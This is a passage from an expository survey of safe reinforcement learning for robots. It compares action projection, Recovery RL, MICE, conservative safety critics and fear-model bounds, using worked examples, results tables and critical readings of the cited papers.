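Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compare two ways to train such a robot. The designer can treat the projection as part of the environment, so that the robot learns what happens when it proposes 0.8, or as the last layer of the policy, so that the robot learns only about the speeds it actually drives at. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best policy earns the same return either way. For some algorithms with randomised policies,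 even the individual training updates are identical.

For deterministic policies, both versions have the same problem, but it arises in different places. The projection changes proposals of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 m/s to 0.3 m/s, so all three produce the same reward and next state. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. If the projection is part of the environment, the Q-values are flat above 0.3 m/s, so they don't train the robot to propose a lower speed. If it is part of the policy, a small change to a proposal above 0.3 m/s doesn't change the executed speed, so the training signal in that direction is zero.

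With several motors, this can leave the robot taking a bad action as well as proposing an unsafe one. In a small quadrotor example with the projection in the environment, the policy was still outside the safe set after 50 updates, and its projected action wasn't the best safe one. In the full experiments, Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more harm when the projection was part of the policy, although with suitable remedies that version could match or beat the one with the projection in the environment.

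The usual remedy is to add a penalty again, this time reducing the agent's reward in proportion to the squared distance between the proposed action and the executed one. With a weight of 2, the robot loses 0.5 of reward for proposing 0.8 m/s and 0.02 for proposing 0.4 m/s, so it learns to propose speeds closer to the safe range. Unlike the fear factor, this penalty only has to help the robot learn, because the projection already keeps it safe. This approach assumes that the designer knows the set of safe actions in each state and that the set is convex, so that every unsafe action has a single nearest safe one, but a learned critic guarantees neither condition.

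Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, shrink risky actions instead. A second network, the regulator, multiplies each component of the action by a factor ρ between 0 and 1. It learns to minimise:

β · (predicted cost of the scaled action) − λ · log ρ

Without the second term, the regulator could shrink every action to zero. If an action has a single component and its predicted cost is proportional to its size, the best scaling factor is λ/(βq), capped at 1, where q is the predicted cost of the original action. With β = 1 and λ = 0.1, an action with a predicted cost of 0.1 or less stays unchanged, one with a cost of 0.2 shrinks to half its size, and one with a cost of 0.5 shrinks to a fifth.

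Dawood and colleagues report up to 126 times fewer violations than recent methods on simulated locomotion tasks. They illustrate the method with a speed limit, where smaller movements are an obvious way to stay safe, and note that costs rise with the size of the action in many robots. But a parcel robot sliding towards the drop needs a hard push to the left. The regulator can weaken a step to the right but can't reverse it, and if the robot does push left, scaling could only weaken the push.

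Zhang and colleagues combine a correction with their penalty on excess cost. The penalty trains the policy, and whenever an action's predicted cost is still above the limit, their algorithm changes the action in up to 20 small steps that each lower the predicted cost. They tested the parts separately on a simulated four-legged robot that had to stay below 1.5 m/s:

| Method | Steps over the speed limit |
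|---|---|
| No safety measure | 95.3% |
| Correction only | 38.9% |
| Penalty only | 5.1% |
| Both | 0.6% |

The correction alone does badly because the uncorrected policy runs so fast that small changes don't bring it back below the limit. The penalty brings the policy close to the limit, and the correction handles the remaining excess. SQRL divides the work in the same way. The correction makes each decision about five times slower, but at 400 decisions per second the method is still fast enough for many robots.

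### Handing control to a second policy

The idea of a separate policy for emergencies is older than the deep safety critic. Srinivasan and colleagues trace it to Hans and colleagues, who in 2008 proposed a *safety function*, learned from data, to estimate how safe an industrial plant's current state is, and a *backup policy* to return the plant from a critical state to a safe one. Eysenbach and colleagues later trained a *reset policy* that returns a robot to its starting position. Thananjeyan and colleagues considered a full reset impractical or inefficient in many cases, so their method, Recovery RL, only has to return the agent to a nearby state where the estimated danger is acceptable.

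The training starts with deliberate failures. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent in various positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a gripper has to lift a red block without toppling its neighbours, they guided the gripper towards the block and added noise to its movements. They collected 20,000 steps for this task, 363 of which contained a violation. The data don't have to show the task being completed. The critic and the recovery policy train on these data before the task policy takes its first step.

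After that, each step works as follows:

1. The task policy, which is trained only for reward, proposes an action.
2. The critic scores it. If the score is at or below the threshold, the agent executes the action. Otherwise, it executes an action from the recovery policy, which is trained only to lower the critic's score.
3. The agent stores the step twice. The data for the critic and the recovery policy contain the action it executed, and the data for the task policy contain the action that the task policy proposed.
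4. The agent updates all the networks.

Because the critic scores the two policies together, its estimate accounts for the recovery policy's help. Suppose a robot a metre from the ledge would fall 40% of the time under the task policy alone, but only 3% if the recovery policy can step in. With a threshold of 10%, a critic trained only on the task policy would trigger the switch to the recovery policy much too early.

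The *relabelling* in step 3 records the action the task policy proposed, even though the robot executed a different one, so that the task policy learns the results of its own proposals. Suppose the task policy proposes a step to the right, the recovery policy steps left instead, and the robot collects no parcels. With relabelling, the task policy learns that proposing right in this position earns nothing. Without it, the task policy would learn only that left earns nothing, and would go on proposing right. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed the relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

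In Markgraf and colleagues' terms, relabelling makes the recovery policy part of the environment, so relabelling should suffer from aliasing too. All rejected proposals in a state lead to the same recovery behaviour, so the task policy can't learn which were nearly acceptable.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with an unconstrained agent, an agent given a fixed penalty per violation, and four methods that use the critic's score to train a single policy. One of these four was SQRL, and another subtracted the score from the reward at every step, much as a fear model does. All four had the same kind of critic as Recovery RL, pre-trained on the same data, so the comparison nearly holds the estimate fixed. The fixed-penalty agent didn't use the critic or the recorded violations, which put it at a disadvantage.

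The measure was (successes + 1) / (violations + 1), counted over the whole of training. It rewards caution heavily. An agent with 49 successes and no violations scores 50, while one with 99 successes and two violations scores 33. By this measure, Recovery RL did between 2 and 20 times as well as the next best method in simulation:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Two navigation tasks, a maze, and a maze seen through a camera | Recovery RL clearly ahead, both with a directly trained recovery policy and with one that plans ahead using a learned model |
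| Lifting the red block | Clearly ahead with planning, much weaker without it |
| Lifting the block while another arm moves about | The same, but with fewer successes than the next best method |
| Surgical robot avoiding obstacles | About three times as good as the next best method |

The physical surgical robot had to guide its tip to within 2 mm of a target, using only camera images, without touching the 3D-printed obstacles. Thananjeyan and colleagues ran each method three times. They compared Recovery RL only with an unconstrained agent and a Lagrangian one, so these results don't show whether Recovery RL would outperform a penalty or a filter.

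Zhang and colleagues came to a less favourable view in their comparison of 2023. They rebuilt several methods on the same learning algorithm and tested them on six simulated tasks. The figures are the percentages of steps in the final tests that broke a safety rule:

| Task | No safety measure | Recovery RL | Lagrange multiplier | Penalty and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 95.34 | 15.10 | 27.17 | 0.63 |
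| Balancing a pole | 12.89 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Following a path | 48.40 | 6.22 | 5.77 | 0.17 |
| Avoiding hazards | 5.41 | 4.06 | 2.47 | 1.49 |
| Pushing a cube | 12.56 | 0.66 | 6.28 | 0.17 |
| Driving | 3.81 | 2.83 | 1.85 | 0.85 |

They conclude that Recovery RL is comparatively ineffective and blame errors in its critic. The final test results are more mixed. Recovery RL did better than the multiplier on two tasks, and the two methods had similar results on the pole and path tasks. (The multiplier's result for the cube may be a mistake, since the table gives the same value and margin of error for another method.) The evidence against Recovery RL from training is stronger, and it matters because the method's main selling point is safe exploration. During training, Recovery RL violated the constraints more often than the multiplier on five of the six tasks. On the path task, for instance,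 it did so in 25% of steps, against 12% for the multiplier.

The most likely explanation for the disagreement is pre-training on recorded failures. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that Recovery RL did much worse without it, and that 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results in the block task. Zhang and colleagues don't mention any pre-training on failures. Their tasks also include rules, such as a speed limit, that an agent can break at every step without ending the episode, whereas a violation always ended the episode in the original tests.

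The paper's combined method has the lowest rate in every row, but in the hazard task it earned about half as much reward as Recovery RL or the multiplier, so some of its safety probably came from doing less.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded who was in control when Recovery RL failed. The figures are the percentages of violations that happened while the recovery policy was active:

| Task | Directly trained recovery | Recovery with planning |
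|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83 | 86 |
| Maze seen through a camera | 72 | 58 |
| Lifting the block | 95 | 98 |
| Lifting the block, with a moving arm | 55 | 27 |
| Surgical robot | 0 | not tested |

In the maze and the ordinary block task, the critic usually flagged the danger before a violation, but the recovery policy couldn't prevent it. Some of these warnings may have come too late, though the violations are still counted as failures of the recovery policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the agent could call a human supervisor at that point. This wouldn't have helped on the surgical robot, where every violation happened while the task policy was in control, after the critic had scored its action as safe enough to execute.

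## Underestimated danger and the estimates that err on the high side

Any learned estimate is sometimes wrong, as the surgical robot's critic was. Because the robot uses the critic's estimates to choose its actions, it tends to reject actions whose danger the critic overestimates and take those whose danger the critic underestimates. Underestimates are therefore overrepresented among the actions it takes.

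### Two actions and a noisy critic

Suppose the parcel robot can step left, with a true 10% risk of a fall, or right, with a true 20% risk. The critic is correct on average, but each estimate is off by 8 percentage points, too high or too low with equal probability, and the two errors are independent. The robot takes the action with the lower estimate:

| Estimate for left | Estimate for right | Action taken | Estimated risk | True risk |
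|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | left | 2% | 10% |
| 2% | 28% | left | 2% | 10% |
| 18% | 12% | right | 12% | 20% |
| 18% | 28% | left | 18% | 10% |
| Average | | | 8.5% | 12.5% |

With a perfect critic, both averages would be 10%. The noise makes the robot's real risk higher and its estimated risk lower, although neither estimate was biased before the robot chose between them. More actions make this worse. If ten actions each have a true risk of 10% and errors of the same size, the lowest estimate is 2% unless all ten errors are positive, which happens about once in 1,000 cases.

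In symbols, if ε is an error that averages zero for each action:

E[min(Q_C(s, a) + ε)] ≤ min Q_C(s, a)

Ordinary Q-learning has the opposite problem, because the maximum of several noisy reward estimates is too high on average. Underestimating a cost is more dangerous than overestimating a reward, since the agent may discover the error by falling rather than by losing some points.

Bootstrapping can turn a small bias into a large one. Suppose a robot is on rough ground where every step in either of two directions costs 1 in wheel wear. With γ = 0.9, the true cost value is 10. If the estimates for the two directions are independent and each is equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low, the lower one is on average 0.25 too low. The target for the previous step uses this lower estimate, so the bias accumulates from step to step. With errors of the same size everywhere, the estimate v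 settles where v = 1 + 0.9 · (v − 0.25), which gives 7.75. Under a budget of 8, the critic would put the robot within budget when it is actually 2 over.

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (ICML 2025), Gao, Ding and colleagues argue that the policy minimises the critic's estimate, even though most constrained learners don't take a minimum over actions in the critic's target. While the agent is over its cost budget, each update changes the policy to lower the estimate, and one way to do that is to favour actions whose cost the critic underestimates. If those actions also earn a high reward, the agent has no reason to give them up. A filter that blocks actions above a risk threshold can also select underestimated ones. If every available action has a true risk of 12% and the threshold is 10%, the only actions that pass are ones whose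 risk the critic has underestimated.

### Checking critics against 1,000 episodes

Gao and colleagues tested two established algorithms for this bias. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), from 2017, looks for the best policy update that meets the cost budget within a *trust region*, a limit on how much the policy may change at once. PID Lagrangian, from 2020, adjusts a Lagrange multiplier according to the current excess cost, its accumulated total and how fast it is growing. At various points in training, they compared the critic's estimates with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were too low for both algorithms in every environment they show. They plot the gap as curves but don't summarise its size.

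An average over 1,000 episodes has little sampling error, so this is good evidence that the critics' estimates were too low, but weaker evidence about the cause. CPO and PID Lagrangian normally fit the critic to costs from the current policy's own episodes, without taking a minimum over actions. A network whose outputs start near zero would also give low estimates until training raised them to the real costs. Gao and colleagues note in their appendix that a random starting value is likely to be too low where the true value is high.

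### MICE and its memory of unsafe states

Their remedy is Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE). It keeps a "flashbulb memory", named after people's vivid recollections of shocking events, and raises the critic's estimates near the states stored there. Each round of training works roughly as follows:

1. The agent stores the unsafe states that the latest policy visited, meaning those with a cost above zero. A fixed random matrix first compresses each state into a shorter list of numbers, which roughly preserves the distances between states.
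2. For every state in the training data, the algorithm finds the ten nearest states in the memory. It gives each one a similarity of ξ / (l² + ξ), where l is the distance and ξ is 0.001.
3. The square root of the sum of these similarities is the *intrinsic cost*, c_I. Gao and colleagues describe it as an approximate count of visits to unsafe regions.
4. The algorithm adds the intrinsic cost, times a factor β, to the critic's target.

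The new target is:

target = c + β · c_I + γ · Q_C(s′, a′)

The similarity falls off quickly with distance. If all ten neighbours are equally far away, the intrinsic cost, before the algorithm normalises it, is:

| Distance to the ten neighbours | Intrinsic cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.16 |
| 0.03 | 2.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.10 |

If the ordinary target for some state is 6 but the true value is 8, an intrinsic cost of 0.5 with β = 4 would close the gap exactly. Nobody knows the right β in advance, so the algorithm adjusts it after each update:

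β ← max(0, γⁿ · (β − α · error / c_I))

Here n is the number of updates so far, α is the critic's learning rate, and the error is the critic's estimate minus the true value. Ignoring γⁿ, suppose β is 1, α is 0.1 and c_I is 0.5. If the estimate is 2 too low, β rises to 1.4, and if it is 2 too high, β falls to 0.6. Either way, the target moves by 0.2, which is α times the size of the error. If the algorithm adjusts β separately for each transition, as the derivation implies, the target moves by the same amount regardless of how close the state is to the memory.

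The true value is unknown too, so the algorithm substitutes the discounted costs from episodes the current policy has just produced. These are probably a much noisier reference than the 1,000-episode averages. Using them also bases the correction on much the same measured costs as the critic's ordinary training.

The factor γⁿ gradually removes the memory's influence. With the discount of 0.99 that Gao and colleagues used, the factor is 0.37 after 100 updates and 0.00004 after 1,000. The intrinsic cost disappears almost at once if n counts every training step of the network, but lasts much longer if n counts rounds of data collection. The critic eventually becomes an ordinary cost critic, and the proof that it converges to the correct values depends on this.

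MICE would make an agent more cautious even if its critic had no bias, because the policy has to keep the sum of real and intrinsic costs within the budget. With a budget of 25 and an expected intrinsic cost of 5, only 20 is left for real costs.

### A fear model inside a cost function

MICE builds something much like the fear model of Lipton and colleagues into a cost value function. Both methods store states that turned out badly, score new states by their resemblance to the stored ones, and include the score in a value target at every step. But Lipton's score lowers the reward learner's target by a fixed weight, while the score in MICE raises a cost critic's target, where it is subject to a budget.

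MICE uses distance to the memory instead of a trained classifier, and it has no fear radius. It stores only the states where a cost occurred. For the parcel robot, the memory would contain the fall but not the last few steps towards the edge. Any steps close enough to the fall in distance would still be flagged, but the warning for earlier steps has to spread back through the critic's estimates.

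Lipton's danger buffer keeps its states permanently, but the memory in MICE contains only unsafe states from the previous round. Gao and colleagues chose this so that the memory matches the current policy, and the trust region helps by keeping each new policy close to the one that filled the memory. The agent therefore doesn't go on avoiding states that were dangerous only because an earlier policy performed poorly.

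The MICE paper cites Lipton's work on forgetting in Q-networks and suggests that the memory helps prevent it, but this choice undermines that claim. Suppose the parcel robot falls a hundred times early in training and then completes a whole round without falling. The memory is now empty, so the intrinsic cost in the next round is zero everywhere, just when a record of the earlier falls would be useful. This problem doesn't show up in the benchmarks, because their budget of 25 lets the agent keep visiting unsafe states, and each visit refills the memory. MICE can help an agent remember hazards that it still meets now and then, but the permanent buffer seems better for a catastrophe that should never happen again.

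Gao and colleagues mention two changes that would bring MICE closer to the fear model. Where unsafe experience is impractical to collect, as in driving, a designer could fill the memory from existing recordings. If the cost signal is noisy, the agent could store every state whose expected future cost exceeds a threshold, so that the memory would contain something like the danger zone.

### What MICE achieved

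The main tests covered eight simulated tasks. In four of them, a point robot or a car drove to a series of goals among eight hazards, or circled an area as fast as it could without crossing the boundaries. In the other four, robots ran in a straight line under a speed limit. The budget was 25, episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, and each method trained for ten million steps with six random seeds.

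Gao and colleagues compared MICE with PID Lagrangian, CUP, Sauté and Simmer. CUP first improves the policy and then projects it back towards the budget. Sauté and Simmer add the remaining safety budget to the agent's state and aim for no violations. In extra tests, Gao and colleagues compared CPO with a version of MICE built on CPO.

The MICE paper gives the violations, too, as learning curves without totals. In the navigation tasks, MICE exceeded the budget much less than the baselines and earned similar or higher rewards. In the running tasks, the paper reports no violations throughout training, which presumably means that the average cost stayed under 25, not that the robots never broke the speed limit. In these tasks, MICE stayed within the budget about as well as Sauté and Simmer and earned higher rewards. The MICE critic's estimates were also clearly higher than those of the baselines,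 and its error approached zero.

Another test replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Rewards fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A likely reason is that a constant raises the estimated cost of every state by the same amount, which gives the policy no direction for reducing its cost. A cautious critic has to raise some estimates more than others to be useful.

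Gao and colleagues also tried training two critics and using the more pessimistic estimate, a standard remedy in ordinary reinforcement learning. In the example with the 10% and 20% risks, if the two critics' errors were independent, the chosen action's estimated risk would average 12.9% and its true risk 11.9%, so the underestimation would become a slight overestimation. If both critics always made the same errors, the second one would change nothing. In the experiments, using two critics reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it, which they attribute to correlation between the networks. The COP-Q critics had a similar weakness, since their estimates became nearly identical when the safety signal was binary.

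### The conservative safety critic

MICE raises its estimates of danger near states where something has already gone wrong. The conservative safety critic (CSC; Bharadhwaj et al., ICLR 2021) raises its estimates for actions that are more likely under the current policy than in the recorded data.

CSC adapts conservative Q-learning, a 2020 method for learning from a fixed set of recordings. An agent that can't try things out may settle on an action that looks good only because the data hardly cover it. Conservative Q-learning therefore lowers the estimated reward of the actions that the policy prefers and raises it for the recorded ones. Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the signs, because for a cost the cautious direction is up:

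loss = − α · (average Q_C over the current policy's actions)

+ α · (average Q_C over the recorded actions)

+ ½ · (average of (Q_C − target)²)

Training lowers the loss, so the first term pushes up the estimated danger of the current policy's actions. The second term pushes down the estimates for actions in the replay buffer, which keeps the critic from raising every estimate. The third is the usual bootstrapped error, which ties the estimates to the observed failures. The weight α, which is not the learning rate in MICE, controls the strength of the first two terms.

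If the critic is a table with a separate entry for each action, we can solve for the lowest loss. An action that the policy takes with probability p, and that makes up a share b of the recorded actions in that state, gets the estimate:

Q_C = target + α · (p/b − 1)

Suppose 80% of the steps in the buffer go left and 20% go right, while the current policy goes left 70% of the time and right 30%. With α = 0.5, as in the experiments, the estimate is 0.25 above its target for a step right and 0.06 below its target for a step left. Averaged over the policy's actions, the estimate is 0.03 too high.

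The critic therefore overestimates the average danger of the policy's actions, but not necessarily the danger of each one. If the policy chooses actions in the same proportions as they appear in the buffer, the critic doesn't overestimate at all. The loss raises estimates most for actions the policy has recently started choosing more often, which is also where selection errors would appear. When a policy shifts towards an action because the critic underestimates its danger, the action's probability under the policy (p) rises before its share of the buffer (b) does, and the loss pushes the estimate back up.

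Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried weights of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found almost the same performance with all three. In the table version, the size of the push differs a hundredfold across these weights, so the result is surprising if conservatism is what reduces the failures. They capped the estimates at 1, which may explain part of the similarity. They don't report a run with α = 0 and everything else unchanged, which would have shown how much the conservative terms contribute.

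### Drawing up to 100 actions

CSC also filters actions, but its pseudocode and text describe the filter differently. In the pseudocode, the agent samples from its policy until it finds an action that scores at or below a threshold, then executes it. According to the text, the agent in practice draws 100 actions and takes the lowest-scoring one that passes, or the lowest-scoring one overall if none does. In this second version, the threshold has no effect on the choice, because the lowest-scoring action that passes is also the lowest-scoring of all.

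If the agent does follow the pseudocode, the threshold is extremely strict:

threshold = (1 − γ) · (allowed failure rate − failure rate in the previous round)

With γ = 0.99, an allowed rate of 5% and a recent rate of 2%, the threshold is 0.0003, and a neural network would rarely output a value that low. If the recent failure rate is above the allowed one, the threshold is negative and no probability estimate can pass. In both versions, the agent therefore probably takes the lowest of 100 scores most of the time. This selection produces the same kind of bias as in the two-action example, now with 100 noisy estimates, and the conservative loss has to outweigh that bias.

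Like SQRL, CSC combines the filter with a Lagrange multiplier, here applied to the raised estimates of cost, and it adds a trust region.

### Failures with a budget of zero

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC in five simulated environments, with four random seeds. The only safety signal was whether the agent had failed:

- A point robot and a car each had to reach a goal without getting stuck in traps. Every step in a trap took one point from a health counter that started at 25, and the agent failed when the counter reached zero.
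- A robot arm had to push an upright block across a table without toppling it, or push a block to a goal without letting it leave a marked rectangle.
- A four-legged robot had to walk as fast as possible without falling. Every method started from a controller that could already stand.

One baseline was CPO. Another was an unconstrained learner, run both with and without a fixed penalty of 10 per failure. The last, which was the most similar to CSC, had a safety critic made of 20 networks and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty, an idea from Eysenbach and colleagues' earlier work on reset policies.

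CSC had significantly fewer failures during training than the baselines (up to 50% fewer, according to the paper's introduction) and earned comparable or better rewards. CPO and the 20-network critic also got close to zero failures eventually, so CSC's advantage was mainly that it got there sooner. This matters for safe exploration, because early failures count as much as late ones. The fixed-penalty baseline was at a disadvantage, because the best penalty can differ greatly between tasks, as the Recovery RL experiments showed, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues report only one value for all five environments.

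Bharadhwaj and colleagues also varied the allowed failure rate. Stricter limits led to fewer failures and slower progress on the task, but even with a limit of zero there were "quite a few" failures. A critic that has never seen a failure can't recognise danger, and the conservative terms only shift its estimates by comparing the policy with the buffer, neither of which contains information about where the traps are. They attribute the failures to the network's errors early in training, and report that the failure rate dropped below the set limit after about 500 episodes. A failure rate can't be negative, so with a limit of zero this can only mean that it came close to zero.

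Bharadhwaj and colleagues found two ways to reduce the early failures in the car task. One was to start with 1,000 recorded steps, each labelled by whether the car was in a trap. The other was to train the critic on a penalty for every step in a trap, not only on the final failure, which gave it a signal well before the health counter ran out. Both methods give the critic information that a binary failure signal lacks, and the researchers call the second an easier setting.

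### When the critic is too cautious

Bharadhwaj and colleagues warn that a much larger α could make their algorithm useless. If the critic scores every action as too dangerous, a filter that keeps drawing actions until it finds an acceptable one never lets the agent move. The limit of 100 draws prevents this, but it also lets unsafe actions through early in training.

Milder overestimation can also do harm. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* describes how heavy penalties for early violations can stop agents from exploring risky regions where the reward is high, which traps them in poor solutions. Ju and colleagues observed that one version of their critic predicted far too much danger when its estimates were uncertain, so the safety layer corrected individual actions that were probably fine.

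Caution doesn't always reduce performance much, though. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent adds a penalty for uncertainty in its model of the environment. When it had to swing up a pole on a cart, a stronger penalty kept it within its constraints without a significant loss of performance, although weaker settings performed better.

In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue that conservative training inflates and flattens the critic's estimates. Flat estimates are a problem when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, because the policy learns from the slope of the estimate, which shows how much safer a slightly different action would be. If the critic gives an 80% risk to every steering angle, the slope is zero and the policy can't improve, even though some angles are safe.

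They compared predicted maps of danger with the true ones in CarGoal2, where a car drives to goals among hazards. Lower figures are better:

| Error in the map | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertainty-weighted critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 0.58 ± 0.29 | 1.95 ± 1.37 | 0.10 ± 0.06 |
| Contrast between safe and unsafe areas | 0.09 ± 0.09 | 0.04 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.05 |
| Sharpness of hazard boundaries | 2.50 ± 0.67 | 3.02 ± 0.27 | 2.16 ± 0.26 |

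The conservative critic's slope errors were on average more than three times as large as the plain critic's. But the two ranges overlap, and the paper, a three-page extended abstract, doesn't report how many runs it covers or what the ± figures measure. The advantage of the uncertainty-weighted critic is clearer, since its range of slope errors lies well below the other two. The second row partly contradicts the argument about flattening, because the conservative critic had the most accurate contrast between safe and unsafe areas. It separated the two but got the shape of the transition between them wrong.

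### Caution where the critic is unsure

The third column covers the method that Bethell and colleagues propose, which varies the strength of the conservative terms from one recorded step to the next. Their measure of uncertainty, u, compares how the critic's parameters affect its estimate for one state and action with how they affect its estimates for the other examples in a batch. The value of u is small when the batch contains many similar examples and large when the example is unusual.

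The formula is easiest to follow for a critic that is just a table. There, u reduces to 1/(n + δ), where n is the number of times that the state and action appear in the batch and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The weight on the conservative terms is then:

weight = log(1 + u) · (2 if the estimated cost is above the batch average, otherwise 1)

Ignoring δ, an action that appears once has u = 1 and a weight of 0.69, while one that appears 20 times has u = 0.05 and a weight of 0.05. These weights rise to 1.39 and 0.10 if the action's estimated cost is above average. The critic therefore stays close to the observed costs for familiar actions, and conservatism mostly affects actions that are rare and have high estimated costs.

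Minimising the printed loss raises the estimated cost of the recorded action and lowers the estimates for randomly drawn alternatives, which is the opposite of what CSC does. This could be a sign error in the paper, or "conservative" may here mean discouraging the agent from repeating costly steps rather than from trying new ones.

The algorithm then refines the critic's most uncertain estimates. It gives each of these examples an artificial cost target, interpolated from nearby examples where the critic's uncertainty is low, and moves the critic a limited distance towards those targets. Without this step, costs were higher in all six tasks that Bethell and colleagues tested. Interpolation assumes that danger varies smoothly, so the target would be too low for a narrow gap in the parcel robot's platform with safe floor on both sides.

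Better maps didn't always mean lower costs. The figures below are the average reward and cost per episode, with the cost limit after each task's name:

| Task (cost limit) | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertainty-weighted critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1) | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 (5) | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 (5) | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
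| CarButton2 (5) | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach (5) | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

Of the three critics, the conservative one had the lowest cost in CarButton1, where the car has to press buttons among hazards, and the uncertainty-weighted one had the highest. The spreads there are about 2 to 3 points of cost, several times the differences between the critics. The spreads are also much larger than the differences in CarGoal2, where the costs are 5.65, 5.28 and 5.05 and the spreads are 2.00, 1.44 and 1.27. The abstract's claim of about 40% fewer safety violations seems to come from a comparison with an agent that has no safety critic, whose cost in CarButton1 was 9.50.

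In the table, the conservative critic earned more reward than the plain one in four of the six tasks, and its cost was higher in four. These results also don't fit very well with the usual view, stated by Bethell and colleagues, that conservative critics lower costs further than plain ones but degrade performance. In CarButton2, for instance, the plain critic kept the cost under the limit but earned little reward, while the conservative critic earned more than twice as much and exceeded the limit. If anything, the plain critic looks overcautious there. The uncertainty-weighted critic has the best reward in four tasks, but its average cost was within the limit in only two.

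An agent can also use low cost estimates on purpose. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the agent a separate exploration policy, which uses an optimistic estimate of an action's cost, near the lower end of the critic's plausible range. If this estimate is within the limit, the policy shifts towards higher reward. Otherwise, it shifts towards lower cost. The agent can then discover that a place is safer than its critic predicts, which a purely cautious agent might never find out. However, the same rule would sometimes lead the parcel robot to walk to the edge to check whether it is safe.

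## What each guarantee promises and what it assumes

Even with a cautious critic, a designer doesn't know how often the robot will fall. Several of the papers include theorems, some of which limit lost reward and others failures. Some of the theorems apply only to the best possible policy, which the robot may reach after many falls or not at all, while others apply to every policy it tries as it learns.

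### The price of a fear penalty

The first theorem of Lipton and colleagues compares π\*, a policy that is best for the original reward, with π̃, a policy that is best once the fear penalty is in place. It measures each policy π by η(π), its average reward per step (with discounting, 1 − γ times the expected return). Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so η does too. If π\* spends at most a share ε of its time in the danger zone, and λ is the fear factor, then:

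η(π\*) ≥ η(π̃) ≥ η(π\*) − λε

The proof is short. The penalty is at most λ per step and applies only in the danger zone, so π\* still scores at least η(π\*) − λε after the penalty. The policy π̃ is the best one under the penalty, so its penalized score is at least as high. Removing the penalty cannot lower that score.

With λ = 5 and ε = 1%, for example, fear reduces the robot's reward by at most 0.05 per step. With λ = 40, as in Adventure Seeker, the bound becomes vacuous once ε reaches 2.5%, because the permitted loss then equals the full range of the reward. Reward in that game keeps rising up to the edge, so the best policy probably stays about as close to the danger zone as the noise allows, and ε may not be small.

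The theorem contains no limit on catastrophes, although the same ingredients give a modest one. Suppose the fear model is perfect, so F is 1 in the danger zone and 0 elsewhere, and let ε̃ be the share of time that π̃ spends there. Each policy is the best at its own objective, which gives two inequalities:

η(π̃) − λε̃ ≥ η(π\*) − λε

η(π\*) ≥ η(π̃)

Together they imply ε̃ ≤ ε. The best policy under the penalty therefore spends no more time in the danger zone than the best policy without it. Lipton and colleagues introduce ε̃ in their proof but don't draw this conclusion. The inequalities also show what the lost reward buys:

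ε − ε̃ ≥ (η(π\*) − η(π̃)) / λ

If λ is 5 and the fearful robot earns 0.04 less per step, it must spend at least 0.8 percentage points less of its time in danger.

The time a robot spends in the danger zone limits how often it can fall. With a fear radius of 5, the last four states before a fall are always in the zone. If the robot spends 1% of its time there and starts again after each fall, it can fall at most once per 400 steps in the long run. This limit is weak because it allows two or three falls in 1,000 steps, and the designer has to know ε to use it.

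None of this covers the learning period, so an agent could fall thousands of times before it reaches π̃ without contradicting the theorem. The safety result also assumes that F is perfect. With a learned fear model, the same argument limits only the average fear score. If the model wrongly scores the left edge of the platform as safe, the argument doesn't limit how long the robot spends there.

### When the fear model makes mistakes

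The second theorem of Lipton and colleagues deals with a learned fear model, F̂. It bounds L, the average return per step, with the true fear penalty included, that the agent loses by planning with F̂ instead of F. With probability at least 1 − ω:

L = O( λ · (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_plan) · (VC + log(1/ω))/N + (γ − γ_plan)/(1 − γ_plan) )

N is the number of training examples. VC is the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible the family of classifiers is by the largest number of examples it can label in every possible way. The agent may plan with a discount factor γ_plan smaller than the real one, γ. Errors in the fear model then spread over fewer steps, but the agent plans less far ahead. With γ = 0.99 and γ_plan = 0.95, the first term shrinks to a fifth, while the second adds 0.8.

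If the two discount factors are equal, only the term λ(VC + log(1/ω))/N remains in the bound. The loss therefore goes to zero as the data grow, but possibly very slowly. The constant in the proof, which the O notation omits, is 3,200. With λ = 40, a VC dimension of 100 and 95% confidence, the agent needs about 130 million independent examples to bring the bound down to 0.1.

A bound that falls as 1/N normally requires some classifier in the family to label all the data correctly. A classifier can rarely do this with fear labels, because similar states end up in both the danger buffer and the safe buffer. This probably happened in Cart-Pole.

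Another weakness is that the proof weights errors by how often the agent visits each state. If 1% of visits are to dangerous states, a fear model that always outputs 0 has an average error of only 1%, even though it misses every dangerous state.

The main theorem also leaves out a term that appears only in the appendix. The agent trains its fear model on states visited by its previous policy, then uses the model to find a new policy, which visits other states. Lipton and colleagues write the extra term as:

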